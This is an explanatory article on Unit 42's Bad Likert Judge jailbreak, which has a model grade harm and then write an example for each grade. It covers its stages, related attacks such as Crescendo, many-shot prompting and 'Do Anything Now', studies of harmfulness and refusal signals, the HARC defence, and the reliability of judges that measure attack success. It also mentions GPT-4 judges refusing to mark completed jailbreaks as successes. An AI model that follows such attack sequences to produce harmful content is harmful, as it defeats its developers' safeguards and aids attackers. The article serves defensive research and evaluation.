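# Bad Likert Judge: the jailbreak that asks a language model to grade harmful content and then write examples

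## What Unit 42 disclosed, and the ideas it builds on

Bad Likert Judge is a way to get a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write content that its developer has trained it to refuse. The attacker first asks the model to act as a judge and grade how harmful texts are, then asks it to write an example for each grade. The example for the highest grade can contain harmful material that the model would have refused to write if asked directly.

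Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the technique on 31 December 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Unit 42 Warns Developers of Technique That Bypasses LLM Guardrails*. The security news site The Hacker News lists the authors as Yongzhe Huang, Yang Ji, Wenjun Hu, Jay Chen, Akshata Rao and Danny Tsechansky. Unit 42's *Bad Likert Judge* says the research is meant to help defenders prepare for attacks that bypass a model's safeguards. The researchers shared their findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members use such intelligence to protect their customers. In tests on six models, the technique succeeded far more often than direct requests for the same content.

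Bad Likert Judge combines two existing ideas. Researchers were already using language models to grade other models' answers for harm in 2023, and earlier in 2024 they had published several attacks that take place over multiple turns of a conversation. Unit 42's contribution was to turn the grading task into an attack.

### Guardrails, jailbreaks and turns

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for malicious software or encouragement to self-harm. This trained refusal behaviour forms the model's internal guardrails. Many products add a content filter, a separate classifier that checks the user's prompt, the model's response or both, and blocks what it judges harmful. Unit 42 uses "guardrails" for the model's own refusal behaviour in its Bad Likert Judge work, but in a comparison of AI platforms' safeguards it uses the word for the external checks and "alignment"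 for what the model learns in training. The main Bad Likert Judge tests target only internal guardrails, so their results describe a model without content filters.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce content it would otherwise refuse to produce. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes the aim as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. On this description, a jailbreak need not teach the model anything, because the model already learned what it needs from vast amounts of text before it was trained to refuse.

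Some jailbreaks fit into one message, which makes them single-turn attacks. A well-known family, "Do Anything Now", tells the model to play a character who has no rules. Other single-turn attacks disguise the forbidden request in an encoding such as Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A multi-turn attack spreads over several messages, and the later ones depend on what the model has already written. (Unit 42 loosely describes multi-turn attacks as running across multiple conversations. Its own technique needs a single conversation, because the second request makes no sense without the first.)

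Unit 42 names three predecessors. One is Crescendo, which Russinovich and two colleagues at Microsoft introduced in April 2024. The attacker starts with a harmless question related to the forbidden subject, then escalates in small steps, each of which refers back to the model's last answer. The researchers compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" tactic in psychology, where a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one.

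Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that fills one very long prompt with invented dialogues, up to 256 in the tests, in which an assistant readily answers harmful questions. The attacker's real question comes at the end, and the model tends to continue the pattern by answering it.

Unit 42's *Deceptive Delight* jailbreak asks a model for a story that combines an unsafe topic with harmless ones, then asks it to elaborate on each (The Hacker News, *Researchers Reveal 'Deceptive Delight' Method to Jailbreak AI Models*, 23 October 2024). Across 8,000 cases and eight models, it succeeded about 65% of the time within three turns.

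Many-shot jailbreaking is a single-turn attack, because all of its fabricated dialogues arrive in one message. The Hacker News confused multi-turn with many-shot attacks when it described Bad Likert Judge as "multi-turn (aka many-shot)" and gave Crescendo and Deceptive Delight as examples of many-shot jailbreaking. None of these three attacks is many-shot, because none depends on a large stock of fake examples.

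Unit 42 says several messages can work better than one because a series of prompts can shift the context in which the model reads the next request, and because safety measures typically look at individual prompts rather than the whole conversation. It offers this explanation as background and did not test it. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) provides some support. It studies circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to interrupt its internal processing when it heads towards harmful output. Earlier work had found that the defence cut the success rate of a range of single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%, but automated multi-turn Crescendo attacks on the defended model were still scored as successful 54.2% of the time.

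The gap is large, but the two figures come from different experiments. In the Crescendo runs, the attacker also had up to ten turns and ten backtracks, each of which meant withdrawing a refused message and trying another. Some of the difference may therefore come from persistence rather than the conversational form itself.

Crescendo and Deceptive Delight both obscure the harmful subject at first, Crescendo by approaching it gradually and Deceptive Delight by surrounding it with pleasant material. Unit 42's Bad Likert Judge can instead state the subject openly in the first message, as something for the model to assess.

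### Why researchers ask models to grade harm

Anyone who tests a jailbreak has to decide which responses count as successes. Unit 42 lists four ways to do this. People can read every response, a program can search for telltale words, a small classifier trained for the job can label the text, or a general-purpose language model can grade it according to written instructions.

Having people read the responses does not scale, and it exposes them to a great deal of toxic text. Unit 42 called a human judge impractical for the thousands of cases in Deceptive Delight. Searching for keywords takes little compute but is crude, because a response can avoid every stock refusal phrase and still contain nothing useful to an attacker. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* that nobody can write an exhaustive list of the phrases that make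 a response a jailbreak, so the judge has to assess meaning.

The paper by Chao and colleagues that introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is a good example of how grading became routine in jailbreak research. In PAIR, one language model writes attack prompts against another. A judge scores each reply, and the attacking model uses the score to revise its next attempt. For general-purpose models acting as the judge, Chao and colleagues wrote instructions with a scale from 1 to 10. A refusal or an irrelevant answer gets a 1. Only a 10, given to a response that fully breaks the rules and answers the request in detail, counts as a jailbreak.

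They also checked how well such judges perform. Three experts labelled 100 pairs of prompts and responses, with 95% agreement, and the researchers compared six automatic judges with the majority view:

| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Failed attacks counted as successes | Successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| List of refusal phrases | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |

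The other three were a newer version of GPT-4 and two more classifiers. GPT-4's judgments came closest to the experts'. Chao and colleagues still chose Llama Guard, an openly available safety classifier from Meta, for the main experiments in the paper's 2024 revision, because they would rather undercount jailbreaks than mistake harmless answers for harmful ones. A jailbreak's reported success rate therefore depends on the judge as well as the attack.

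A safety-trained model used as a judge can also refuse to give the correct verdict. When Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the results of Crescendo, it sometimes wrote that a response had completed the forbidden task but then refused to mark it a success, on the grounds that doing so would violate its safety rules. They added a second round of GPT-4 grading to review the first judge's reasoning, which greatly reduced such errors. The same model does the grading and the refusing, and a developer cannot easily train one behavior without affecting the other.

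Researchers still use models as judges. *PsychoPass* (2026) has a model rate each response in a Crescendo conversation from 0 to 1 and counts 0.8 as success. The circuit-breaker study also used a model as scorer, found that its verdicts did not always match the researchers' own definition of a jailbreak, and supplemented it with five manual attacks.

By the end of 2024, researchers routinely asked language models to grade text for harmfulness, and a model that refused every such request would have been useless for this work. Bad Likert Judge uses the same task. Unit 42 reasons that a model that can distinguish degrees of harm has learned what makes content harmful, and that an indirect request can draw on that knowledge without triggering a refusal.

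### What kind of scale it is

Bad Likert Judge is named after the Likert scale, a standard questionnaire tool invented by the psychologist Rensis Likert. Respondents mark how much they agree with a statement. On a five-point version, 1 means strong disagreement and 5 means strong agreement, according to SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak uses models’ evaluation skills against them*.

Unit 42 defines the Likert scale in the same way, but the grades in its jailbreak describe content, from text with no harmful information at the bottom to text with a great deal of it at the top. The model isn't asked to agree or disagree with a statement. Strictly speaking, this is an ordered rating scale, so SC Media's term "Likert-like" is more precise.

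The difference matters because a real agreement scale would give the model much less to work from. In a questionnaire about soup, a Likert item would offer the statement "this soup is salty" and ask how far the taster agrees. A cook couldn't learn how to make the soup from the answer "strongly agree". An ordered rating scale might define its top grade as soup with more than two teaspoons of salt per litre, which a cook could follow. Unit 42's scale is closer to this second kind, since each grade describes the text that would earn it.

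### Two judges, one experiment

Two models act as judges in Unit 42's work, and its terminology makes them easy to confuse. One is the target model, the model under attack. The attacker asks it to judge harmfulness only as a pretext for getting it to write text afterward. The results are based on that text, and the target model's grades play no part in them.

Unit 42 used a separate evaluator model to decide whether each attack had worked. The evaluator scored the target's response on a three-level scale. The lowest score went to a refusal or a response with no harmful information, the middle one to a response that was relevant but not detailed enough to do harm, and the highest to very specific information or detailed steps. The researchers checked the evaluator's scores against scores people had assigned by hand.

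Unit 42 uses the term "evaluator prompt" for both its opening message to the target and its instructions to the evaluator model. Both prompts contain a graded scale of harm, but Unit 42 warns in the appendix that the two scales are unrelated. A text that the target writes as an example of its top grade may therefore get a low score from the evaluator.

### Which models Unit 42 tested

Unit 42 attached two caveats to its results, in nearly the same words it had used for Deceptive Delight. It could not test every model and did not want to create false impressions about particular providers, so it anonymised the six it tested as Models 1 to 6. It also cautioned that the technique targets "edge cases" and does not necessarily reflect typical use. Unit 42 adds that it believes most AI models are safe when people operate them responsibly.

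The second caveat is partly fair, since hardly anyone asks a chatbot to grade malware tutorials. But jailbreaks are deliberate, so a company has reason to worry if its product faces even a few determined attackers. Because the tested models are anonymous, outsiders cannot repeat the test on them or find out whether a given developer has since fixed the weakness.

The Hacker News nevertheless wrote that the six models came from Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, without giving a source. Montalbano's article *‘Bad Likert Judge’ Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails of OpenAI, Other Top LLMs* listed the same companies, but with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in place of Microsoft, and attributed the whole sentence containing the list to the researchers. SC Media reported only that Unit 42 had chosen not to name the models.

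Nothing in Unit 42's description of its tests supports the press's list of six companies. The article names some companies, but not as makers of the tested models. Unit 42 drew its categories of harmful content partly from the public pages of Azure OpenAI Service, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it mentions Google as the developer of a text classifier called BERT. Anthropic, whose usage policy it consulted, is not on the press's list. Unit 42 also refers readers to pages about widely used content filters, where a company could appear because it supplies filters, even if it made none of the tested models.

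The journalists may have got the names directly from Unit 42, since they list six companies and Unit 42 tested six models. Even so, the list would reveal little about which models were tested or how each performed. Amazon and Microsoft both sell access to models that other companies developed, so "Microsoft" could mean a model from OpenAI, and no report connects any company with a particular numbered result. Unit 42 did name the developer in a later test. *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* describes attacks on the Chinese company's models using Bad Likert Judge, Deceptive Delight and Crescendo.

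## How grading turns into writing harmful text

A Bad Likert Judge attack takes two messages, sometimes three or four. Unit 42 illustrates it with malware and a two-grade scale. The steps are the same for a harmless subject, so suppose a shop wants to sort its customers' letters by rudeness.

### The stages of the attack

The attacker's first message asks the target model to grade texts written by other language models and includes a marking guide that describes what a text must contain to earn each grade. For the shop, grade 1 could be a polite complaint, grade 2 a curt and sarcastic one, and grade 3 a letter that insults a member of staff several times. At this point, the attacker only needs the model to agree to do the grading. If the subject is forbidden, a cautious model may refuse straight away because the guide names the subject openly. The attempt can also fail if the guide is vague,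 such as one that defines the top grade only as "very rude".

In the second message, the attacker asks the model for a sample text at each grade. The model writes a polite letter, a sarcastic letter and an insulting letter, and the attacker keeps the insulting one. Unit 42 doesn't describe any step in which the model grades anything.

This stage can fail if the model refuses outright, or if it writes the two milder letters but declines the third. The model can also write a third letter that mentions insults without containing any, such as a summary saying that the customer used some insults. Unit 42 had a similar problem when it tried to extract system prompts, because most of the models gave relevant answers that were too generic to do harm.

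If the top sample falls short, the attacker asks the model to lengthen it or add detail. Unit 42 observed that one or two such rounds often produce more harmful text. In the shop's case, the attacker asks the model to expand its third letter, and the model returns a longer one with more insults. The model may still refuse, or add length without substance.

Most chatbots would write a rude letter if asked directly, so the example shows only how the attack works. When the subject is forbidden, the text is just as harmful when written as a sample, so a response filter can still catch it.

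### Unit 42's explanation

Unit 42 argues that a model that can grade harmful content has already learned what such content looks like, and that an indirect request can draw on that learning without triggering a refusal. Unit 42 uses Anthropic's term "features" for what the model has learned.

This argument has a gap, because being able to grade malware tutorials does not by itself mean that a model knows what to put in one. Many people can tell a good violin from a bad one but couldn't build either.

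The argument is more convincing as a claim about refusal, that a model's knowledge of harm is separate enough from its decision to refuse that the knowledge can be active without leading to a refusal. Researchers can test this, at least in models whose internal workings they can inspect.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A language model turns each token of a prompt (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, which every layer then revises. To find a concept in these numbers, researchers average them over a set of harmful prompts and over a set of harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and the further a new prompt's numbers lie along it, the more strongly the model represents the concept. Researchers can also add the direction to the numbers while the model runs, which is called steering, to see whether the model's behaviour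 changes.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to show that harmfulness and refusal have different directions. In their conference slides, Zhao and colleagues reported that the similarity between the two directions in Llama 2 was about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Harmfulness and refusal also show up at different places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted resembled harmful requests that it refused. A few tokens later, after the formatting markers that follow the instruction, they resembled harmless requests that it accepted.

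Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make it refuse harmless instructions, so a refusal alone is not enough to distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model after each instruction whether the instruction could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

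A reader of the online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may be shallow and may directly prompt words that express refusal. This is consistent with Unit 42's account, because if refusal is a shallow reaction to certain prompts, an unusual prompt is more likely to avoid triggering it.

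Zhao and colleagues also examined jailbreak prompts. The refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. Unit 42's explanation requires this combination, though other jailbreaks may work differently.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found such differences, working mainly with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama, the directions for harmfulness and refusal are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. In Qwen, the two directions are only weakly related in most layers.

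Three jailbreaks had different effects on Llama's harmfulness and refusal signals as it read the prompt. "Do Anything Now" suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. PAIR's rewritten requests left some refusal signal but produced a weaker harmfulness signal than ordinary harmless prompts. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as computer code, suppressed both. Once the model began to write its harmful answer, both signals came back strongly for the first two attacks, too late to stop it, and more weakly for CodeAttack.

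Only "Do Anything Now" fits Unit 42's explanation well. Chua and colleagues did not test Bad Likert Judge, and its trace is hard to guess. The attacker names the subject openly, which should produce a strong harmfulness signal. But grading harmful text is also a legitimate task, so it would not be a mistake for a model to represent the first message as harmless.

Chua and colleagues used these findings to develop a training method called Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC). It penalises the model when a harmful prompt fails to activate both signals, or when a harmless prompt activates either. The same penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of the response, to catch requests whose harm becomes apparent only once the model starts responding. Other parts of the training teach the model to write refusals and to keep its answers to harmless prompts close to those it gave before the training.

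The researchers then tried four jailbreaks on each model and compared HARC with ordinary training on the same prompts and refusals. They also counted refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous:

| Model | Training | Average attack success | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% |
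| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Most of the fall in attack success came with ordinary refusal training, so HARC's reported reduction overstates what the coupling adds. The coupling more clearly helped with harmless questions, which the models refused less often instead of more often. Their average scores on five tests of general ability barely changed. CodeAttack remained the hardest attack to stop. Its success rate on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%, as expected for an attack that leaves little harmfulness signal to couple with refusal.

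HARC has limits even against attacks it handles well. Someone with access to the model's weights could undo it with about 160 harmful training examples. Chua and colleagues also did not test it against attackers who know how it works and design prompts to defeat it.

In these results, strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing blocked more jailbreaks, which supports the idea that a weak link is part of why some jailbreaks succeed. It is unknown whether HARC would stop Bad Likert Judge. HARC might also make a model refuse legitimate requests to grade harmful text, because grading requires the model to recognise harm without refusing. None of the tests of usefulness in the HARC experiments involved this kind of grading.

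In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) also found that a model can still register a request as harmful after its refusal fails.

### When the conversation makes harm look harmless

A competing explanation is that the failure happens earlier. The conversation may change how the model represents its own output, so that harmful text no longer registers as harmful and nothing triggers a refusal.

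*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, a 2025 study of circuit breakers, examined five successful Crescendo conversations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and in a version of that model with circuit breakers. The study kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model received with it. A small classifier trained on single-turn examples then labelled the model's internal representation of each token in the answer as harmful or benign.

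The classifier labelled fewer tokens harmful as the model received more turns. The sharpest drop usually came between one turn and two, which may be relevant to an attack as short as Bad Likert Judge. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the share of harmful tokens rose significantly.

If Unit 42's account is right, a model that writes a top-grade sample should show a strong harmfulness signal and a weak refusal signal. If the rival account is right, the harmfulness signal should itself be weak. This matters for defence because training such as HARC can only strengthen the response to a signal that exists. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that their method would have no signal to work with if an attack erased it.

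Five conversations with one model and its hardened version are limited evidence. The researchers also acknowledge that their classifier may have detected some difference other than harmfulness between its training examples and the Crescendo answers. Their explanation depends on each Crescendo message lacking explicit harmful context, but the marking guide in Bad Likert Judge can supply that context at the start.

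Newer evidence suggests the opposite. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) ran Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks on three open models from different developers. Harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from harmless ones in the models' activations as the turns accumulated. The researchers suggest that later messages may simply be more explicit. The direction that represented harmfulness was only weakly related to the one that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which they used as a stand-in for refusal. These results are correlations, and the researchers did not use steering to test cause and effect.

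Both studies can be right, because they measured at different points. Husieva and Alvarez took their readings at the end of the user's message, while the 2025 study took them from the model's answer. A model might represent a request as harmful but its own reply as benign. HARC's finding that the harmfulness signal returns during writing counts against this explanation, but it comes from single-turn attacks.

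On balance, the evidence favors the view that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. This separation appears in several model families, and steering experiments support it. That makes Unit 42's explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is correct for Bad Likert Judge. Researchers could test it directly by running the attack on an open model and measuring the harmfulness and refusal signals after each message and during the answer.

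### The parts that Unit 42 did not test separately

Unit 42 compared the complete technique with direct requests for the same content. It didn't separately vary the scale, the judge role, the request for examples or the number of turns, so we can't tell from its results which of them matter. A plain request for one polite letter and one rude letter might work as well as the grading exercise. The detailed description of the top grade might also account for most of the attack's success, whatever role the model is given. If the attack succeeded just as often without the judging, Unit 42's explanation would be much less convincing.

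The follow-up messages add another uncertainty, because an attempt with two extra rounds has more chances to succeed than a single direct request. Unit 42 does not report how many of its successes needed those rounds.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on five other multi-turn jailbreaks, changing one component at a time. It found that the way an attack generates its messages explained most of the variation in success.

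There is some indirect evidence on the number of turns. In the 2025 study, the researchers pasted entire Crescendo conversations into a single message. The internal readings were nearly identical and the attack generally still worked, although an attacker would also have had to write the model's earlier answers. But when Husieva and Alvarez compressed conversations in this way, the harmfulness signal generally became harder to read.

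Promptfoo, a tool for testing applications built on language models, includes a version of Bad Likert Judge that uses a single message, so its developers evidently thought the attack could work without a conversation. Promptfoo's *Likert-based Jailbreaks Strategy* describes the message, which uses a two-grade scale, but gives no success rates. The developers also present the task as academic research, so a measured success rate would not isolate the effect of removing the turns.

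## How much the technique raised attack success

Unit 42 reports in its summary that Bad Likert Judge raised the attack success rate by "more than 60%" on average, but later in the same article it gives the average increase as "over 75 percentage points". Both figures describe the same experiment on six models, and the higher one cannot be correct given Unit 42's own results.

The researchers chose topics in eight categories: malware, illegal activities, weapons that kill indiscriminately, sexual content, self-harm, hate, harassment and system prompt leakage, which means getting a model to reveal the hidden instructions its operator gave it. They first sent requests on these topics directly to each model as a baseline, then asked for the same content using Bad Likert Judge. Content filters were off.

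The evaluator model graded the responses on its three-level scale. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Unit 42 doesn't say which grade counted as a success, but it treats relevant, generic answers as failures, so presumably only the top grade counted.

The dataset had 1,440 cases, but Unit 42 does not say whether that is the number per model or the total for all six. This affects how far to trust the figures for single categories. If each model faced 1,440 cases, each category had about 180, and a result of 67% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points. If 1,440 is the total, each category had about 30 cases per model, and the margin is about 17 points. Unit 42 reports results of 85% and 88%, and no whole number of successes out of 30 rounds to either, so 1,440 could be the total only if the cases were split unevenly.

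### Results for the six models

Unit 42 gives two sets of average attack success rates that seem to conflict. In its text, the averages under attack are 81% for Model 1 and 72%, 73%, 74%, 32% and 77% for Models 2 to 6, respectively. Its chart shows 77.7% for Model 1 and 87.6% for Model 6, and SC Media reports 36.9% for Model 5.

The two sets of averages differ because those in the text include system prompt leakage, where the attack success rate was 100% for Model 1 and 0% for the other five. Without that category, the text averages for Models 1, 5 and 6 become about 78%, 37% and 88%, which match the other set.

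The same calculation gives the attack figures for Models 2 to 4 in the table below. The approximate baselines are averages of the category baselines in Unit 42's text, again excluding leakage. Both calculations assume that every category counts equally.

| Model | Direct requests | Bad Likert Judge | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 77.7% | 77.7 |
| 2 | about 1% | about 82% | about 81 |
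| 3 | about 4% | about 83% | about 80 |
| 4 | about 3% | about 85% | about 82 |
| 5 | about 6% | 36.9% | about 31 |
| 6 | 59.4% | 87.6% | 28.2 |

Unit 42 says that Model 4 had the largest rise, at more than 80 points, and the table agrees, though only just.

Models 1 to 4 refused almost everything when asked directly but complied about four times out of five under attack. Model 5 complied much less often under attack. Model 6 had the smallest increase, but only because it already complied with most direct requests, which Unit 42 attributes to weak guardrails. The size of the increase is therefore a misleading measure of safety, since it would rank Model 6, the least safe model, as the safest.

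### Sixty points or seventy-five

The rises in the table average about 63 points. An average of 75 across six models would require a total of 450. Model 6 rose 28.2 points, and Model 5 could have risen at most 36.9, even from a baseline of zero. The other four would have to account for the remaining 385 or so, about 96 each, and none of them had an overall ASR anywhere near that high.

SC Media reports an average ASR of 71.6% under attack. The baselines average about 12%, so the rise is similar, at about 60 points. The 71.6% doesn't quite match Unit 42's numbers, which average about 75% without leakage and 68% with it, but the rise is close to 60 points whichever is right.

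Unit 42's "more than 60%" is therefore correct if it means percentage points, but far too low as a relative increase, since the average ASR grew about sixfold. The figure of 75 may be the average success rate under attack, mislabelled as the rise, though this is a guess. Techopedia's *‘Bad Likert Judge’ AI Jailbreak Tricks Popular Chatbots* gives it as both an average increase and an average success rate, and only the second is close to the data.

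### Which content was easiest to get

Direct requests succeeded most often for harassment, with a baseline attack success rate of 20% in Models 3 and 4, 40% in Model 5 and 60% in Model 6. In the other categories, Models 1 to 5 refused nearly every direct request. The only exception was illegal activities, with a baseline of 6% in Models 2 and 3.

Excluding leakage, the category in which the attack succeeded most often differed by model. It was sexual content for Model 1 (88%), weapons and malware for Model 2 (88% each), hate and malware for Model 3 (90% each), sexual content and harassment for Model 4 (90% each), hate for Model 5 (93%) and harassment for Model 6 (95%). Weapons had the lowest success rate for Model 1, at 67%, but tied for the highest for Model 2. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each category may have had few cases.

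Model 5's low average of 36.9% is misleading because the attack's success varied widely by category. It succeeded in 93% of hate cases and more than 75% of harassment cases, but in only 11% of cases about illegal activities. For the average to be that low, the other four categories must have averaged about 20% or less. Model 5 was much better protected against requests for malware or weapons than against requests for hateful text.

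System prompt leakage was the only category where the technique usually failed to raise attack success. The success rate stayed at 0% in five models and rose from 0% to 100% in Model 1. Bad Likert Judge asks for an example, and for most kinds of harmful content an invented example is harmful in itself. An insult still hurts and malware still runs when the model presents it as a sample. But an invented system prompt is useless to an attacker, who needs the real one.

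The responses fit this explanation. Most of the models answered that they would not output harmful content or had been trained on a broad dataset, which is true of any chatbot. Unit 42 doesn't explain why Model 1 was different, or say whether the evaluator could compare the answers with Model 1's real system prompt. If it couldn't, the evaluator may have counted a detailed but invented answer as a leak.

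### How accurate the evaluator was

Unit 42 reports that its evaluator had a precision of 0.85 on a benchmark of hand-graded responses, so 85% of the responses it counted as successful attacks were successful. Its recall was 0.83, so it caught 83% of the successful attacks. Overall, 85% of its verdicts were right.

The two kinds of error partly cancel out. If a batch of responses contains 100 real successes, the evaluator finds 83 of them and wrongly counts about 15 failures as successes, so it reports about 98. The total is almost right, although about 32 individual verdicts are wrong.

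This only works for a batch with a similar mix of successes and failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a general formula:

expected ASR = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Unit 42 does not report the evaluator's false positive rate, which is the share of failed attacks it counts as successes, but the other figures imply about 13%. If the evaluator made errors at these rates on every kind of response, it would report an ASR of about 13% even when every attack failed, and no more than 83% when every attack succeeded. Unit 42's results fall outside both limits. Model 1's baseline was 0% in all eight categories, and Model 6 reached 87.6% under attack.

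So the error rates must depend on the kind of response. Plain refusals are easy to grade, and the zeros suggest that the evaluator almost never got one wrong. Its false positives must come mostly from substantial but harmless responses. If half of the failures in Unit 42's benchmark were plain refusals, for instance, the evaluator misjudged about 26% of the others. An attack that replaces refusals with long answers therefore produces more of the responses that the evaluator is likely to misjudge.

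The baselines are therefore more trustworthy than the results under attack. If the evaluator caught every real success but also counted 30% of failed attacks as successes, Model 1's true rate would be about 68% instead of 77.7%, still far above its baseline of zero. Model 5's would be about 10% instead of 36.9%, hardly above its baseline. So the finding that the technique raised attack success would hold for Models 1 to 4 even if the evaluator were fairly inaccurate, but it might not hold for Model 5.

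Precision also falls when real successes are rare. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judges on 330 responses, none of them refusals. People had labelled only 73 of these as successful. One judge was right 85.5% of the time, about as often as Unit 42's evaluator, but only 64.7% of the responses it counted as successes were real. Unit 42's precision figure of 0.85 may likewise be too high for Model 5.

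*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) both recommend correcting the reported ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision. This would cut Unit 42's average under attack from about 75% to 64%. However, the correction ignores successes that the judge misses, and Gao warns that it doesn't help when low recall is the main problem.

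Unit 42's evaluator compares well with the judges in Gao's test, which used 596 responses labelled by people. A purpose-built classifier had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.84. Three small general-purpose models had recalls of 0.65, 0.17 and 0.06, so the weakest missed 94% of the harmful responses. Gao had not tuned the models' instructions, which may partly explain their lower recall.

A judge can also make different mistakes on different models' responses. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two. In practice, two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. Unit 42 broke down its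 evaluator's accuracy by category but not by target model, so small gaps between the models it tested mean little.

### Other judges, other success rates

Several studies from 2026 kept the responses fixed and changed only the judge. The most extreme result is in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack success rate was 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. For one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

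Unit 42 didn't use keyword matching, but judges that read for meaning also disagree with each other. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same 1,040 responses to a single attack on two Llama models. For Llama 3, the judges' ASRs ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 5.0%. One judge rated Llama 3 safer than the other model and another rated it less safe, while the human labels showed little difference between the two.

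All eight judges rejected 918 responses and accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator considered successful. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator had rejected, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly ones that mentioned bombs or other weapons. Unit 42's zero baselines suggest that its evaluator did not count refusals as successful attacks.

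Wan and colleagues also took one judge's grades on a scale from 1 to 5 and changed only the grade needed for success. The ASR was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% with a cutoff of 5. Unit 42's three-level scale requires the same choice of cutoff. Counting the middle grade as a success would have raised the ASR for system prompt leakage, where most models gave relevant but generic answers.

The reported success rate can depend heavily on the cutoff for success. A Techopedia reporter tried Bad Likert Judge on Gemini 1.5 Flash, ChatGPT 4o-mini and DeepSeek and declared it "100% effective" on all three. But the article describes the answers as moderate and general, and Gemini refused to write malicious code. Unit 42 would probably have given many of those answers the middle grade on its scale and counted them as failures.

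Multi-turn attacks have the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, Foot-In-The-Door's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, while Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%. Without the responses to Bad Likert Judge, it's hard to say whether its success rate would fall as much as Foot-In-The-Door's or as little as Crescendo's. Unit 42 did require very specific information or detailed steps, which is a fairly strict standard and a point in its favour.

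In the most pessimistic finding, from Schwinn and colleagues, automated judges did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. The test was unusually hard because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded nearly all the plain refusals. The result has little bearing on Unit 42's baselines, but it is a reason for caution about how the responses under attack were judged.

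The tools that companies use to check their own systems also have this problem. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a popular program that scans language models for weaknesses, mostly by matching patterns in the text. When they added a language model as a second judge, its verdicts differed from Garak's on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories.

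### One request against a conversation

Even with a perfect judge, the comparison would be questionable because it sets one direct request against a conversation of two to four messages. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing, and that succeeding in one attempt is different from succeeding at least once in many. If each attempt independently works with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

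In one test, Llama 2 received 160 requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a setting that made its responses highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, though with a different judge. Some of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the 83% overstates the danger.

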